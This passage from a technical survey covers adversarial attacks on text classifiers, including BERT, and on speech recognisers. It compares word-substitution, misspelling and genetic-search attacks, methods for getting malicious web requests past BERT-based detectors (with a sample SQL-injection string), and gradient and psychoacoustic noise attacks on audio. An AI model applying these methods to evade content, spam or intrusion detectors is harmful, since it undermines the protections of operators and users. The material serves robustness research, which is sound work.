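TextFooler uses counter-fitted embeddings, which researchers have adjusted to bring synonyms together and move antonyms such as "good" and "bad" apart. But each word has the same embedding in every sentence. In one of Jin and colleagues' examples, TextFooler changed "One man shows the ransom money" to "One man testify the ransom money". "Testify" is close to a different sense of "show" from the one used here, and the new sentence is also ungrammatical.

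Masked language models take the rest of the sentence into account. BERT learned to predict hidden words, so BAE hides a word and uses BERT's predictions to fill the gap. But a word can fit the gap without meaning the same thing. *BERT-ATTACK* (2020) gives the example "I like the cat", where "dog" would fit just as well. BERT-Attack therefore leaves the original word visible, which gives replacements closer in meaning and allows one run of BERT to cover every position in the text. BERT still doesn't distinguish synonyms from antonyms, so the attack uses a dictionary to remove antonyms in tasks where they matter. Besides replacing words, CLARE can insert new ones and merge neighbouring ones.

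No source of substitute words is best for every kind of text. Against BERT on English film reviews, TextAttack's version of TextFooler succeeded 88.7% of the time and BAE 61.5%. In *destroR*, Ahmed, Shareen and colleagues (2025) found the opposite on adversarially trained Bangla sentiment classifiers, where BAE succeeded 54.2% of the time and TextFooler 32.1%. This may be because Bangla has fewer synonym resources than English.

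The constraints also affect these results. TextAttack's version of BAE requires the altered text to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.936 to the original, while its version of BERT-Attack requires only 0.2. If BERT-Attack succeeds more often than BAE, the reason may be this looser limit rather than a better use of BERT.

### Greedy, beam and genetic search

If each of the 12 words in our review has five acceptable replacements, each position has six options, including the original word. That gives 6¹² − 1, or about 2.2 billion, altered reviews. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) compared ways of searching such a space while keeping the transformations and constraints the same.

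For an attack that needs three changes, the methods work as follows:

- Ranked greedy search, as in TextFooler, uses 12 queries to rank the words and 15 to test replacements for the top three, or 27 in total.
- Plain greedy search tests every possible change, keeps the best and repeats. That takes 60 + 55 + 50 = 165 queries.
- Beam search with eight texts needs up to 60 + 8 × 55 + 8 × 50 = 900 queries.
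- A genetic algorithm keeps a population of 60 texts. In each of up to 20 generations, it changes one word per text and tests all five replacements, for a maximum of about 6,000 queries.
- Particle swarm optimization also keeps 60 texts, but it tests every possible change to each one and combines each text with the best ones found so far. The maximum is about 72,000 queries.

The table shows success rates for three sources of replacement words against BERT on Yelp business reviews, which are much longer. The last column gives the average number of queries per successful attack with WordNet.

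| Search method | Embeddings | HowNet | WordNet | Queries with WordNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, random order | 29.9% | 72.3% | 53.9% | 118 |
| Greedy, ranked by gradient | 33.2% | 77.6% | 53.7% | 94 |
| Greedy, ranked by deletion | 33.7% | 91.9% | 54.3% | 238 |
| Plain greedy | 39.5% | 93.2% | 63.2% | 1,480 |
| Beam search, eight texts | 42.7% | 95.6% | 67.3% | 9,674 |
| Genetic algorithm | 37.6% | 89.3% | 62.1% | 8,257 |
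| Particle swarm | 47.2% | 96.6% | 74.9% | 28,971 |

The source of substitute words and its constraints affected the success rate more than the search method did. With embeddings, the best method's success rate was about 17 percentage points higher than the worst's. Switching from embeddings to HowNet raised every method's success rate by at least 42 points. The HowNet searches had no minimum word similarity, which probably gave them more words to try.

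This makes some older comparisons unreliable. Yoo and colleagues point out that Jin and colleagues compared TextFooler with Alzantot's genetic attack without giving both the same constraints. The published success rates on IMDB reviews were 99.7% for TextFooler and 97.0% for Alzantot's attack. When Morris and colleagues ran a faster version of Alzantot's attack with stricter fluency limits, it succeeded 73.0% of the time.

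Across all the tests, particle swarm optimization succeeded 1.2% more often than beam search on average, but needed about six times as many queries. The genetic algorithm was usually worse than beam search and often needed more queries. Yoo and colleagues recommend beam search for texts of a sentence or two. For longer texts, they recommend ranked greedy search, or beam search or particle swarm if time doesn't matter. Beam search also changes fewer words. With embeddings on the Yelp reviews, it changed 3.2% of the words, compared with 6.9% for greedy search ranked by deletion.

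Ranking the words seems to matter much more in Jin and colleagues' results than in Yoo and colleagues'. When Jin and colleagues replaced words in random order instead of ranked order, BERT's accuracy under attack on short film reviews rose from 11.5% to 68.3%. In Yoo and colleagues' tests with embeddings on the same dataset, the attack succeeded 17.6% of the time with random order and 17.0% with ranking by deletion. The results probably differ because Jin and colleagues held the share of changed words fixed, while Yoo and colleagues let the attack continue through the whole text. Ranking helps an attack succeed with few changes, but it matters less when the attack can change as many words as the similarity limits allow.

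A tester with white-box access can rank all the words with one gradient computation instead of deleting them one by one. A2T does this, then chooses replacements much as TextFooler does. On short film reviews with embeddings, Yoo and colleagues found that ranking by gradient reduced the average number of queries from 29 to 14. But it didn't make attacks more successful overall. Ranking by deletion, or by replacing each word with an "unknown" token, did as well or better in 12 of 15 comparisons.

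### Misspelling words

DeepWordBug ranks words in a similar way but misspells them instead of replacing them. It inserts, deletes or substitutes a character, or swaps two neighbouring ones. A classifier may not recognise "contrievd", or may split it into tokens that have little to do with "contrived". HotFlip makes similar edits, but it needs gradients to choose them.

TextBugger combines misspellings with word replacement. It can also replace a character with one that looks almost the same, such as a Latin "a" with a Cyrillic "а". A person reading the text would probably not notice, but the classifier receives a different character.

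Against BERT, TextAttack's version of DeepWordBug succeeded on 78.2% of short film reviews and 60.7% of news articles. It edits each word at most once, and even a swap counts as two character edits, so misspelling all 12 words of our review would take at most 24 edits, which is within its limit of 30. It picks the position of each edit at random instead of trying them all, so a second run may succeed where the first failed.

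Training a model on misspellings gives limited protection against synonyms. Morris and colleagues trained their small sentiment classifier on DeepWordBug's misspelled examples for 75 epochs, or passes through the training data. This raised its accuracy under DeepWordBug from 23.46% to 44.74%, but its accuracy under TextFooler, which substitutes synonyms, rose only from 2.23% to 13.42%. Training on TextFooler's examples instead raised accuracy under TextFooler to 29.63%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered text from 77.30% to 61.85%.

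### An evolutionary attack from 2026

GAversary brought back genetic search in June 2026. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) compares it with BAE and A2T. GAversary stores each altered text as a list of replacements. For "green grapes are very tasty", one list might change "grapes" to "apples" and "very" to "highly".

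GAversary starts with a population of texts, each with up to five replacements. It favours the texts that bring the classifier closest to an error and combines them in pairs. Each replacement in a parent has a 50% chance of passing to the child. The attack then hides a random word in the child and uses up to four words on either side to estimate what embedding would fit the gap. It tests words with similar embeddings and keeps the one that moves the classifier furthest towards an error.

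These are the results against BERT on short film reviews and AG News articles:

| Dataset and attack | Accuracy | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, no attack | 84.24% | none | none |
| Reviews, A2T | 59.76% | 12.03% | 18 |
| Reviews, BAE | 36.49% | 13.73% | 63 |
| Reviews, GAversary | 19.51% | 20.74% | 133 |
| News, no attack | 95.14% | none | none |
| News, A2T | 82.86% | 7.70% | 27 |
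| News, BAE | 81.55% | 7.28% | 123 |
| News, GAversary | 73.17% | 12.26% | 218 |

GAversary left the lowest accuracy on both datasets, but genetic search may not be the reason. Singh and colleagues set no limits on part of speech or similarity for GAversary, whereas TextAttack's version of BAE limits both. Yoo and colleagues tested every method under the same constraints, and their results suggest that a simple beam search over GAversary's replacements might do just as well.

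TextFooler may be a stronger attack than GAversary, but Singh and colleagues didn't test it. GAversary changed BERT's classification of about 77% of the film reviews that BERT had classified correctly, and it changed 20.74% of the words. In 2020, TextAttack's version of TextFooler succeeded on 88.7% of reviews from the same dataset and changed 18.7% of the words. Both studies used pretrained models from the TextAttack library, but they may have attacked different reviews.

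The query counts are also puzzling. Singh and colleagues give the population size as 60 in the text and 20 in the settings table. Even 20 texts with five changes each would take at least 100 queries before the first generation, but the attack averaged only 89 against one of the smaller networks. It may often succeed while creating the first population, in which case the evolutionary part contributes less than the name suggests.

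### Rewriting whole sentences

A language model can also rewrite the entire sentence. Ahmed and colleagues tested two such attacks in Bangla. Their paraphrase attack uses a model trained to reword sentences, while their back-translation attack translates the text into English and back. They compared both with TextFooler, BAE and an attack of their own that uses a masked language model to replace one word.

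They ran the attacks on five classifiers after adversarial training and averaged the success rates over four datasets:

| Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|
| BAE | 54.2% |
| TextFooler | 32.1% |
| Back-translation | 21.5% |
| Paraphrase | 15.3% |
| One-word replacement | 0.2% |

Ahmed and colleagues attribute the lower success of rewriting to the requirement that the new sentence be fluent and keep its meaning. But the rewriting attacks also tried only one new version of each text, while TextFooler and BAE could use the classifier's scores to choose each change. Ahmed and colleagues suggest generating several versions and keeping the most harmful, which would be a fairer test. The 15.3% and 21.5% are therefore weak evidence of how well a language model could do with repeated attempts.

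One-word replacement, which succeeded 0.2% of the time, is an even clearer example of a weak attack making models look robust. BAE also uses a masked language model, but it can change several words and succeeded more than half the time.

The study reports these rates only for classifiers that had already undergone adversarial training, so we can't tell from them how much the training helped. BAE succeeded 51.7% of the time against classifiers trained on all the attack types together, compared with 56.2% against those trained on paraphrases alone. Each result comes from a single training run, and nobody checked by hand whether the altered sentences had kept their meaning. Ahmed and colleagues did not test larger language models because they had only one consumer graphics card.

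### When the text is a web request

Web requests have to work as well as make sense. *WADBERT* introduces a detector for malicious ones, such as those meant to send harmful commands to a website's database. The detector processes the web address separately from the request's parameters, such as a username or product number. Without an adversarial attack, it was right more than 99% of the time on two datasets of requests, CSIC2010 and SR-BH2020.

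The paper tests it with five substitution attacks. A2T-MLM is a version of A2T that takes its replacements from a masked language model.

| Attack | CSIC2010: success | Words changed | SR-BH2020: success | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 15.8% | 7.1% | 18.6% | 2.0% |
| BERT-Attack | 16.6% | 8.3% | 26.5% | 2.7% |
| BAE | 20.7% | 8.3% | 22.9% | 2.5% |
| CLARE | 24.5% | 36.8% | 31.3% | 28.5% |
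| A2T-MLM | 35.1% | 10.8% | 36.3% | 4.4% |

TextFooler, which did very well on English reviews, came last on both datasets. Its embeddings probably offered few useful replacements for names like "getUserName", which have no obvious synonyms.

*WADBERT* suggests that A2T-MLM did best because it ranks words by gradient. That seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Yoo and colleagues found that ranking by gradient rarely led to more successes than ranking by deletion. A2T-MLM's choice of replacements or its constraints may matter more. Running it again with deletion ranking and everything else unchanged would show how much the gradient ranking contributes.

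A larger problem is that many of the altered requests may no longer be attacks. Suppose a login request contains the text ' or 'a'='a, which can trick a badly written website into accepting any password. If a substitution attack changes "or" to "perhaps", the database will reject the command, so the request is harmless and a detector is correct to let it through. *WADBERT* warns that a high similarity score doesn't guarantee that a request still follows the rules of HTTP, the protocol browsers use to talk to websites, or that it still does what the attacker intended. Changing one word in a long request barely affects the score but can disable the attack.

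The success rates also seem to include harmless requests that the detector wrongly flagged after the change. On CSIC2010, the reported accuracies under attack match the success rates only if the accuracy before the attack is 99.71%, which is the detector's accuracy on harmless and malicious requests together. An attacker has little reason to make a harmless request look malicious, so a tester should report the rate for malicious requests separately.

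A more realistic test would use only changes that keep the request working, and would check that they do by sending the altered requests to a test copy of the website. For example, reversing the order of the parameters normally leaves a request's effect unchanged, but it lowered the F1 score, which reflects both missed attacks and false alarms, by 2.5 to 11.4 percentage points for the six other detectors in the study. WADBERT ignores parameter order by design, so its score did not fall. It also decodes disguised characters in the parameters before reading them, so a tester would need other kinds of change to challenge it. *WADBERT* cites one possible starting point, WAF-A-MoLE, which searches for altered database attacks that get past web firewalls.

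## Whether an attacked text keeps its meaning

Suppose an attack deletes "not" from a film review that describes the film as "not bad". A sentiment classifier that switches from "positive" to "negative" has classified the new text correctly, so the altered review isn't an adversarial example. Attack software may still record a success, because it checks only that the prediction has changed and that the text meets the similarity limits.

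In practice, attacks sometimes change a text's meaning. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) describes a review that calls a film watchable but "hardly memorable". TextFooler changed "hardly" to "just", and BERT switched from "negative" to "positive". In another review, TextFooler changed a "riveting" film to a "baffling" one. BERT then labeled the review "negative", as most readers probably would.

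Changing a text's meaning doesn't always change its correct label. When GBDA replaced Turkey with Barcelona in a news item, the item became false but its topic stayed the same. Conversely, Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that separates modern from Early Modern English, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. Much of the dispute over success rates arises because some researchers call an altered text valid only if it keeps its meaning, while others call it valid if readers would still give it the same label.

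### Why similarity scores miss reversals

Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Antonyms can be close together in ordinary word embeddings, but the counter-fitted embeddings used in TextFooler largely avoid this.

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, measured how well a threshold on these embeddings separates true synonyms from other replacements, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The threshold scored 0.980 against antonyms but only 0.627 against synonyms of the wrong sense, such as "urge" for "recommend" in "I highly recommend it". It scored 0.433, worse than guessing, against other forms of the same word, such as "recommends", so a stricter threshold tends to keep ungrammatical word forms and discard real synonyms.

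Comparing whole sentences brings the problem with antonyms back. Imagine an encoder that averages the embeddings of n unrelated words, all of length 1. If an attack replaces one word with another whose similarity to it is c, then

sentence similarity = (n − 1 + c) / n

In a 12-word review, replacing one word with an antonym with c = 0 gives a similarity score of 0.917, and replacing it with a synonym with c = 0.7 gives 0.975. In a 40-word review, the scores are 0.975 and 0.993. A threshold of 0.95 would reject the antonym in the short review but accept it in the long one.

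Real encoders do more than average word vectors, but Chiang and Lee found a similar weakness in the Universal Sentence Encoder, which TextFooler uses. Replacing words with antonyms lowered its similarity scores about as much as replacing them with synonyms. Even when they replaced up to ten words with random common ones, the average similarity stayed above roughly 0.80. Many attacks set their minimum similarity at about 0.85 or lower.

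A dictionary doesn't guarantee valid replacements either. Chiang and Lee examined 26,600 replacements by PWWS, an attack that uses the WordNet dictionary. Only 20.2% were synonyms of the original word in the sense the text used, while 75.4% matched a different sense of the word. Software identified the senses, so some of these classifications may be wrong.

### How the threshold sets the success rate

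In *BERT is Robust!*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) ran TextFooler against BERT with several sets of limits. The last two columns show TextFooler's success rates.

| Minimum word similarity | Minimum sentence similarity | Sentence compared with | News articles | Business reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.878 | Previous version | 85.0% | 90.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.878 | Original | 25.0% | 49.2% |
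| 0.7 | 0.85 | Original | 22.5% | 42.6% |
| 0.7 | 0.90 | Original | 11.6% | 25.2% |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | Original | 7.5% | 11.1% |

The first two rows have the same thresholds, so they show how much TextFooler gains by moving away from the original in small steps. A similarity of 0.878 corresponds to an angle of 28.6°. Three such steps in the same direction add up to 85.8°, a similarity to the original of only 0.07, although each step passes the check against the previous version. On news articles, comparing with the original instead removed most of the attack's successes.

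### Matching the thresholds to human judgement

These results don't show which threshold is right. To find out, Morris and colleagues asked people to judge texts altered by TextFooler and by Alzantot's genetic attack. They took 100 successful examples for each combination of attack and dataset and showed each original beside its altered version, with the differences highlighted. For each example, ten crowd workers rated their agreement that the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

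To count an attacked text as keeping its meaning, Morris and colleagues required an average rating of 4 ("agree"). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70. According to a grammar checker, 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of the genetic attack's had more errors than the originals.

Earlier human studies were more favourable. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018), which introduced the genetic attack, reported that people classified its texts correctly and found them similar to the originals. The wording of the question participants were asked may explain part of the difference. Morris and colleagues warn that people tend to call two texts "similar" when the texts share most of their words, even if the meanings differ.

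They then used further ratings to choose new TextFooler limits of 0.9 for word similarity and 0.98 for sentence similarity. They also rejected texts in which the grammar checker found new errors. A tester shouldn't use the 0.98 limit in a version of TextFooler that uses the Universal Sentence Encoder, because it applies to a different encoder.

The average rating rose to about 4 on all three datasets that people judged, and the success rate fell sharply. The last two columns show the results after Morris and colleagues removed one of the new limits.

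| Dataset | Original TextFooler | All new limits | Without word limit | Without sentence limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews (IMDB) | 85.0% | 13.9% | 87.1% | 45.0% |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | 93.2% | 5.3% | 74.6% | 22.9% |
| Short film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% | 52.9% | 28.7% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 94.5% | 7.2% | 69.8% | 31.2% |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 95.1% | 14.8% | 82.7% | 44.4% |

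The word limit reduced the attack's success rate the most. A better search would not have recovered much of that loss, at least on short film reviews, where a genetic search under the same limits succeeded 12.0% of the time.

The low adjusted rates leave out some valid attacks and include some ungrammatical ones. Hauser and colleagues object that the new thresholds discard many replacements that people considered valid, because Morris and colleagues chose the level at which people agreed on average. Chiang and Lee object that the strict limits favour ungrammatical word forms, which the grammar checker often misses. When they introduced an average of 4.37 verb errors per text, the checker detected only 0.97. One of Morris and colleagues' examples changes "Skip the film" to "Skip the films".

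### Is BERT robust after all?

Hauser and colleagues estimate that 96% to 99% of successful attacks on BERT don't preserve meaning. They collected 100 word replacements, with some surrounding text, from each of four attacks. Ten workers rated each replacement from 1 to 7, and those averaging at least 5 ("somewhat agree") counted as valid. The valid share was 24% for TextFooler, 13% for PWWS, 7% for BERT-Attack and 3% for BAE.

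An altered text counted as valid only if every replacement in it was valid. If a share v of replacements is valid, and each replacement's validity is independent of the others, a text with i replacements is valid with probability vⁱ. For TextFooler, v is 24%, so the probability is 5.8% with two replacements and 1.4% with three. Averaging over the number of replacements per text gives an estimate of about 4% valid texts for TextFooler and 1% for BAE.

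Hauser and colleagues acknowledge that replacements aren't independent but consider their estimate generous, partly because readers may be less tolerant of several changes at once. But valid replacements may cluster in texts that are easy to reword. Suppose 48% of replacements are valid in half the texts and none are in the other half. The overall share would still be 24%, but 11.5% of texts with two replacements would be valid instead of 5.8%.

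More seriously, this standard is stricter than the definition of an adversarial example requires. If a replacement changes a plot detail but leaves a review clearly positive, a classifier that labels the review negative is still wrong.

The claim in the title *BERT is Robust!* also rests on a defence. Hauser and colleagues trained BERT on texts with random replacements, then had it classify eight randomly reworded versions of each input and combined the scores. TextFooler's success rate on news fell from 85.0% to 3.9%. But they ran TextFooler against the model without the rewording step, which they added afterwards. An attacker who could query the whole system might do better, and Hauser and colleagues leave that test to future work.

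### Asking readers for the label

In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) tested whether readers would still give altered reviews their original label. They showed 378 people original and altered reviews from three sentiment datasets, one at a time. Participants labelled each review positive or negative and said whether they thought a computer had altered it. The table shows seven of the nine attacks tested. FGA is a faster version of Alzantot's attack.

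| Source of the text | Readers gave the original label | Readers suspected alteration |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered reviews | 88.8% | 21.4% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% |
| Particle swarm | 63.5% | 68.5% |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| All nine attacks | 71.9% | 60.3% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so readers often had little idea of the original label after a BAE or CLARE attack. BAE did worse than TextFooler despite its stricter threshold for sentence similarity, perhaps because the words BERT predicts don't have to mean the same as the words they replace.

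Dyrmishi and colleagues report that readers put 28% of altered texts in the wrong class. But readers disagreed with the dataset's label on 11% of unaltered reviews, so the attacks account for about 17 percentage points of the 28%. TextFooler's score was not significantly below that of the unaltered reviews. With only about 210 judgements per attack, though, the study could have missed a small difference.

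These figures can correct earlier success rates on short film reviews, though only roughly, because the studies used different models and texts. Multiplying TextFooler's 88.7% by 0.859 gives about 76%, while correcting BAE's 61.5% gives about 34%. TextFooler's corrected rate is still far above the 10.6% that Morris and colleagues found under strict limits on meaning. Its reported rate therefore greatly overstates how often it rewords a text faithfully, but overstates how often the classifier is wrong by much less.

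### Misspellings that readers can undo

Another reply to the criticism is to change characters instead of words. Morris and colleagues accept that a misspelled text keeps its meaning as long as readers can work out the intended words. Dyrmishi and colleagues left such attacks out of their study because readers notice misspellings easily and a spelling checker can often reverse them. Misspellings are therefore a weaker threat to a system with a spelling checker, but this doesn't make them invalid.

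The same debate applies to CLIP, a model that places images and captions in one embedding space. In *Robustness in Both Domains*, Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP's text encoder to resist attacks but left out word-level attacks because these often change a text's meaning. They cite Hou and colleagues, who found that 56.5% of their own word-level attacks changed the meaning.

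Character edits can also change one word into another, such as "cat" into "car". Abad Rocamora and colleagues train the encoder to give an altered caption nearly the same embedding as the original, so such an edit would teach the model to treat a cat and a car as similar. They therefore forbade edits that created a new English word during training. Without this rule, the model's accuracy on ImageNet photographs fell from 74.7% to 65.5%, which the learned similarity between such words may explain. The final model of the same size, trained with the rule, scored 72.6%.

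The rule doesn't protect everything. Changing "2 dead" to "3 dead" creates no new English word but changes the facts.

Changing just one character per news article lowered the ordinary CLIP model's accuracy from 74.4% to 44.7%. With robust text and image encoders, accuracy under the same attack was 63.2%. This test didn't apply the rule against new words, but one changed word would rarely alter an article's topic, so the result is strong evidence of a real weakness. CLIP wasn't trained specifically to classify news, however, so the result doesn't show how a specialised classifier would do.

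### When the text only has to work

An attacker may not care whether a text reads naturally. Morris and colleagues give the example of people sharing an illegal PDF. Readers know someone has altered it but don't mind as long as they can understand it. A spammer could also accept clumsy wording if the recipient understands the offer and can follow the link.

Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that spam, phishing, fake news and hate speech must also work on human readers. A phishing email with strange vocabulary may get past the filter but fail to fool anyone. In their study, readers suspected 86.8% of the altered texts whose meaning they found unclear, but only 25.5% of those they found very clear.

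However, the questionnaire told participants that a program might have altered the texts, so they were probably more alert than ordinary recipients. Suspicion also matters less for abuse than for phishing, because a clumsy insult can still hurt its target. A tester should therefore decide what the text has to achieve and measure whether it does. For spam, the tester could ask readers what the message offers and how they would respond.

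A tester can check whether an altered computer command still works by running it. *WADBERT* describes requests that disguise "<" as "%253C". Such a request still works on a server that decodes the text twice, which recovers the "<", but the attack may fail on a server that decodes it only once and gets "%3C".

### Language models as judges of meaning

Human studies are slow, so researchers increasingly ask a language model whether two texts mean the same. To check such a judge, they often use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

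kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two judges each accept 80% of texts and agree on 88%. Chance alone would give 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% agreement, so kappa is 0.20/0.32, or about 0.63.

*Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) provides the most relevant test. A language model judged whether adversarial rewrites were equivalent to the originals. On 150 examples, its agreement with two people, measured by kappa, was 0.68 and 0.64, while the two people's agreement with each other was 0.63. The model therefore agreed with the people about as well as they agreed with each other, but kappas at this level still leave many texts in dispute.

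Language models do better on easier comparisons. In *CIPHER* (2026), a model judged whether a differently worded answer matched a reference answer, and its kappa with people was 0.91. In *Edit Recommendation* (2026), a model judged whether two requests would lead to the same edit, and it agreed with one person on 93 of 100 pairs (kappa 0.86). Neither result shows how these models would handle text that an attack has distorted.

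Asking the judge several times doesn't catch most of its mistakes. The judge in *Edit Recommendation* voted three times on each pair. It disagreed with the person on two of the four pairs where its votes split, and on five pairs where all three votes were the same. A tester who sent only split votes to a person would have missed those five.

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) proposes a statistical test for deciding whether a language model can replace human annotators. For adversarial text, the test should use examples from the attack being evaluated, because a model that recognises ordinary paraphrases may miss a reversed negation.

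The judge is less reliable if the attack uses it during the search. If it wrongly accepts 10% of invalid texts and its errors are independent, an attack that tries 20 invalid texts has an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted. Chiang and Lee found that TextFooler's strict version similarly exploited errors that the grammar checker missed. A tester can use a language model to filter candidates during the search, but people should then check a random sample of the final successes.

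## Speech: gradient attacks on sound waves

A digital recording is a list of air-pressure readings, scaled to between −1 and 1. Speech recognisers usually work with 16,000 readings, or samples, per second, so a ten-second recording has 160,000 of them. In a 16-bit file, the possible values are only about 0.00003 apart, so an attack can treat the samples as continuous and round them at the end, as image attacks do with pixels. A recogniser outputs text, but the attacker changes only the sound, so there is no need to round an embedding back to a real word.

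PGD works on sound waves almost unchanged. *DUAP* (Sun, Jin and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the signed gradient step instead of adding it, to lower the loss for a transcript and speaker chosen by the attacker. Speech attacks differ more from image attacks in the loss, in how to measure the size of a change, and in what happens to a sound between a loudspeaker and a microphone.

### From the transcription loss to the samples

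Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, first turns the waveform into a spectrogram, which gives the energy at each frequency in each short time window. This step uses only sums, squares and logarithms, so a gradient can pass back through it. Other recognisers, such as Wav2Vec 2.0, feed the samples straight into a neural network.

Suppose a stretch of audio has four samples, (0.3, 0.1, −0.3, −0.1). To measure one frequency, the software multiplies the samples by each of two wave patterns, (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1), and adds up the products for each pattern, which gives 0.6 and 0.2. The energy is 0.6² + 0.2² = 0.40. The derivatives of the log energy with respect to the four samples are (3, 1, −3, −1).

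Suppose the loss rises when this log energy falls. A signed step of 0.01 then gives (0.29, 0.09, −0.29, −0.09). The energy falls to 0.369 and its logarithm falls by 0.081, close to the gradient's estimate of 0.08. In a real recording, each sample's gradient sums its effects on many frequencies and overlapping stretches of time.

The loss depends on the type of recogniser. Wav2Vec 2.0 and the older DeepSpeech use connectionist temporal classification (CTC). For every short frame of sound, the model gives a probability to each character and to a blank. Merging repeated characters and then dropping the blanks produces the transcript, so several sequences of characters and blanks can produce the same text, and CTC adds up their probabilities.

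Suppose a recording has two frames with these probabilities:

| | a | b | blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Frame 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The transcript "a" can come from "a" twice, from "a" and then a blank, or from a blank and then "a". Its probability is 0.30 + 0.24 + 0.15 = 0.69, so the loss is −log 0.69 = 0.37. The transcript "b" has a probability of 0.08 and a loss of 2.53. An untargeted attack raises the loss for "a", while an attack targeting "b" lowers the loss for "b".

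Because CTC loss covers every possible timing of the letters, the attacker doesn't have to decide when each one should occur, and the same loss works for recordings of any length. But a transcript can't have more characters than the recording has frames, so a short recording limits how long the target transcript can be.

Whisper's encoder processes the sound, and its decoder writes the text one token at a time, using the sound and the tokens so far. The loss is the sum of the tokens' cross-entropies. If the three tokens of a transcript have probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.8, the loss is 0.69 + 0.11 + 0.22 = 1.02. *GhostPrefix* (Liu, Innuganti and Yan, 2026) gives the first token extra weight in some of its attacks on Whisper because that token is harder to control than the later ones.

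Both losses are only proxies for the transcript, and either can change considerably without changing the words the recogniser outputs. A tester therefore has to run the recogniser on the final audio and read the transcript.

### Transcripts, keywords and speakers

A keyword recogniser chooses from a short list of commands, and a speaker recogniser can choose from a list of enrolled people. These are classification tasks, so an attack either changes the class or doesn't. A transcript can be slightly wrong or completely wrong, and researchers usually measure the difference with the word error rate (WER):

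WER = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words in the correct transcript

If someone says "turn the lights on" and the recogniser outputs "turn the light on please", one word is wrong and one is added, so the WER is 2/4, or 50%. An empty transcript has a WER of 100%, and a long invented one can exceed that.

Under Liu and colleagues' untargeted attack, six Whisper models had word error rates (WERs) of 99.7% to 103.4%. An empty transcript would score 100%, so the attack may have made these models output little or no text. Two versions of Omnilingual ASR, Meta's multilingual recogniser, reached 151% and 181%, so they must have added many words that nobody said.

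Targeted attacks usually count as successful only if the transcript exactly matches the attacker's text. Sun and colleagues optimise their noise towards a target text, but they count an attack as successful whenever at least half of the characters are wrong. Their success rates therefore measure disruption and give little evidence of whether an attacker can dictate the transcript.

The same noise works against speaker recognition. A speaker recogniser turns a recording into an embedding and compares it with the average embedding of each enrolled person. Sun and colleagues enrolled 81 people and tried to make recordings of 80 of them pass as the remaining one. They optimised the noise on three speaker recognisers and tested it on six, where it succeeded 99.9% to 100% of the time, compared with about 1.2% for guessing.

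### Loudness, masking and the first speech attacks

Carlini and Wagner brought their optimisation approach from images to speech in *Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018). They computed separate noise for each recording and could make DeepSpeech transcribe it as a text of their choice. They limited the loudness of the noise, measured in decibels relative to the recording.

A common version of this measure is the signal-to-noise ratio:

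SNR = 20 · log₁₀( ‖x‖₂ / ‖δ‖₂ )

At 20 dB, the noise has a tenth of the speech's amplitude and a hundredth of its energy. At 0 dB, the two have equal energy, and below 0 dB the noise is louder than the speech.

Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing the Unspoken*, prefer SNR to a norm such as L2 or L∞ because norms match human hearing poorly. But for any one recording, a minimum SNR is an L2 budget scaled to the loudness of the speech. The scaling keeps the noise from drowning out a quiet speaker, as a fixed budget could, but SNR doesn't account for which frequencies the noise uses.

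Frequency matters because a loud sound hides quieter ones close to it in pitch, an effect called masking. Suppose an attack adds the same amount of noise in three places in a spectrogram. The levels below are relative to the loudest component of the recording.

| Place | Quietest audible noise | Added noise | Headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beside a loud vowel | −30 dB | −40 dB | 10 dB |
| Beside a softer consonant | −35 dB | −40 dB | 5 dB |
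| In a quiet gap | −55 dB | −40 dB | −15 dB |

All three additions contribute equally to the L2 distance, but a listener would hear only the one in the quiet gap.

Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues used masking to hide noise from listeners in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (2019). They estimated the audible level with the hearing model from MPEG-1, the standard behind MP3 files. *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* (Makarov, Schönherr and Gerkmann, 2025) sets out the calculation, which replaces negative headroom with zero, rescales the values to the range 0 to 1, and multiplies the gradient by the result. Here the factors are 1, 0.5 and 0, so the next step changes the noise beside the vowel at full strength and leaves the noise in the gap unchanged.

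Leaving that noise alone doesn't make it quieter, so Sun and colleagues instead penalise noise above the audible level, much as CPGD penalises table rows that break a rule. If the recording's loudest component has a magnitude of 10, the noise in each place has a magnitude of 0.1, and the limit in the gap is 0.018. The penalty is the difference, 0.082, and its gradient pushes the noise in the gap down.

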